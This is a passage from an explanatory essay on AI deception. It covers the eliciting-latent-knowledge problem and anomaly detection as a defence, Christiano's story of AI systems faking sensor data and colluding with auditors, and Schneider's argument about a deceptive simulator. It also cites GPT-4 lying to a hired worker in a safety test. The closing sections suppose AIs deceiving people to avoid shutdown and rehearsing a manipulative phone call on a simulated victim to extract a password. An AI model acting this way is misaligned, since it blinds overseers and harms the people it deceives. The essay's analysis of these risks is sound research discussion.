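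However, two very different reporters could get every training question right. One, the "direct translator", puts the AI's own information into words. The other, the "human simulator", answers with what a person would conclude from the video. They disagree only when the video would fool people. People can't create reliable training examples of those cases because they would give the wrong answers themselves. If their training answers contain mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it makes the same mistakes.

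The Alignment Research Center, which published the thought experiment, later looked for a way around this. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes first finding the normal explanation for the diamond appearing on camera, which is that it is still in the vault reflecting light, and then testing whether the same explanation accounts for a new video. Its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* also relies on the idea that tampering produces the right picture in an abnormal way. One difficulty is that harmless changes, such as a new camera, can also alter how the picture is produced, so the method would need to distinguish these from tampering.

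### A society that sees only good news

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had written a story about a whole society in the same position. AI systems run its factories, investments and armies, and people judge them by their results. At first the systems cheat in ways that people can catch. A factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened. In a war game, drones let the enemy capture a city because they can corrupt the messages coming out of it.

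People respond by adding cameras, auditing the auditors and penalising any fraud discovered later. This works for years, but AI systems gradually take over the design of the cameras and communications as well. Eventually they seize the sensors and data centres, fill the records with permanent good news, and kill or stop anyone who tries to interfere.

Nobody in Christiano's story lives in a simulation. People can walk into a real factory and take a robot apart, and some do, but they can't work out what its components are for. The Arup employee could catch the fraud with one enquiry because the answer was easy to understand, whereas people in Christiano's society can no longer interpret what they find when they inspect their machines.

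Some readers doubted that so many AI systems would keep the secret, since an inspecting AI could earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano answered that people would train some systems to explain risks to them, so the plot's dangers would have to be ones people couldn't understand even when told about them. He also said the story assumed a harder technical problem and a worse outcome than he expected. The story therefore shows how AI systems could deceive people with false indicators instead of a simulated world, but not that this is likely.

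### Is our own world the deception?

Schneider considers a much larger deception, in which a superintelligence created our entire world. Her imaginary AI, Pandora, makes a simulation as different from her own world as possible. She gives it made-up laws of physics, a false history and an invented religion, then fills it with deceptive AI systems. Schneider argues in five steps that people should take the possibility of living in such a world seriously:

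1. If civilisations survive long enough to simulate worlds like ours, and want to, we are more likely than not to be in a simulation, because there would be more simulated worlds than original ones. This is her version of the simulation argument.
2. The Earth is a young planet. The historian Steven Dick estimates that extraterrestrial intelligence, if it exists, could be between 1.7 and 8 billion years old.
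3. The most advanced civilisations have probably merged with their AI or given way to it, because machines are easier to copy, back up and improve. If we are in a simulation, its architect is therefore probably a superintelligent AI.
4. AI systems are hard to align with their makers' wishes, and some already deceive people. In a safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out software, and falsely told the worker that it was a person with poor eyesight.
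5. There is therefore a real chance that the architect of our world meant to deceive us.

Schneider says this chance "may not even reach ten percent". She assumes that we are probably in a simulation, so anyone who doubts this should lower the figure. If the chance of deception is 10% given that we are in a simulation, someone who puts the chance of being in one at 20% should put the chance of being in a deceptive one at 2%.

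Bostrom's simulation argument concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations develop the technology to simulate people like us, almost none of those that do are interested in using it that way, or we are almost certainly simulated. It doesn't establish that we are in a simulation. Schneider acknowledges that she is assuming the argument's conclusion. Without that assumption, she still thinks a deceptive simulation is possible, but only in the remote way that Descartes's demon is.

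Another problem with the second and third steps is that their evidence comes from inside our world. If Pandora invented our physics and history, we can't infer anything about who lives in her universe from the ages of our planets. The evidence is most useful if she copied her own universe faithfully, which is the least deceptive thing she could have done. Schneider could answer that unreliable evidence should make us even less confident about our world, but that would only repeat the argument about the demon.

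The fourth step also doesn't fully support Schneider's conclusion. GPT-4 told a worker one lie to finish a task, which is evidence that AI systems may resort to partial fabrication, but hardly evidence that an AI would build a universe to mislead its inhabitants.

### Real spoons and false histories

Schneider presents her argument as a reply to Chalmers, who holds that simulated worlds are real. In *The Matrix*, a child tells the hero that there is no spoon. Chalmers thinks the child should have said that there is a digital spoon. It is ultimately made of bits, but it has a shape, holds soup and exists when nobody is looking. People who had always lived with such spoons would be right to believe in them, even if they were wrong about what the spoons were made of.

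Schneider accepts that the spoon is real but points out that "real" can also mean "not an illusion". Physicists who simulate particle collisions try to represent them accurately, whereas Pandora sets out to mislead. Schneider concludes that a world can be as solid as ours and still be an illusion.

Her case is strongest for Pandora's false history. If the simulation began in 1950, people inside it who believe the Romans built roads are mistaken, even if the roads are real. The made-up laws of physics are different because they do govern the simulated world. Physicists who discover them learn something true about their world, and are mistaken only if they assume the same laws hold in Pandora's universe.

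Chalmers accepts that someone who has only recently entered a simulation would have many false beliefs about their surroundings, and this applies to the person in the fabricated flat. They learned the word "sister" from a real sister, so the voice on the phone is not their sister's, even if it belongs to a real digital being.

### Why would an AI build a full simulation?

Pandora doesn't need to deceive the people in her world to protect herself, because they can't reach her computer and she can rewrite their memories or switch them off. An AI like her would only build a deceptive world if it wanted something from the simulation itself, such as entertainment or an experiment.

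An AI could have reasons to deceive people, such as avoiding shutdown or obtaining money and computers. But it could do these things by falsifying a report, and often it wouldn't need to deceive anyone, because it could persuade people with good arguments, pay them or threaten them. A full simulation makes sense only if it gives the AI something that these methods can't.

An AI might simulate a world because its goal is to give people certain experiences. Suppose its developers trained it to make people feel safe and happy, and a pleasant simulation did this more reliably than improving the real world. The simulation would then serve the AI's goal directly, and deception would be a side effect. But drugs or direct brain stimulation might produce the same feelings with much less computation.

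A convincing simulation of someone's office might also be worth building, even for ten minutes of use, if only that person knows something the AI needs, such as a password, and will reveal it only in familiar surroundings. But the AI would probably try a forged phone call first, since nobody yet has the technology to build such a simulation.

The most practical reason for an AI to simulate a world may be to rehearse a deception. An AI that planned to deceive a real person by phone could first try the call on a simulated version of them, as testers do with AI models. It could repeat the call a thousand times with different opening lines and use whichever worked best. The simulation might need only a language model that imitated the person's way of talking. But rehearsal couldn't supply facts that the AI lacked, such as a joke that only the real person and a friend know.
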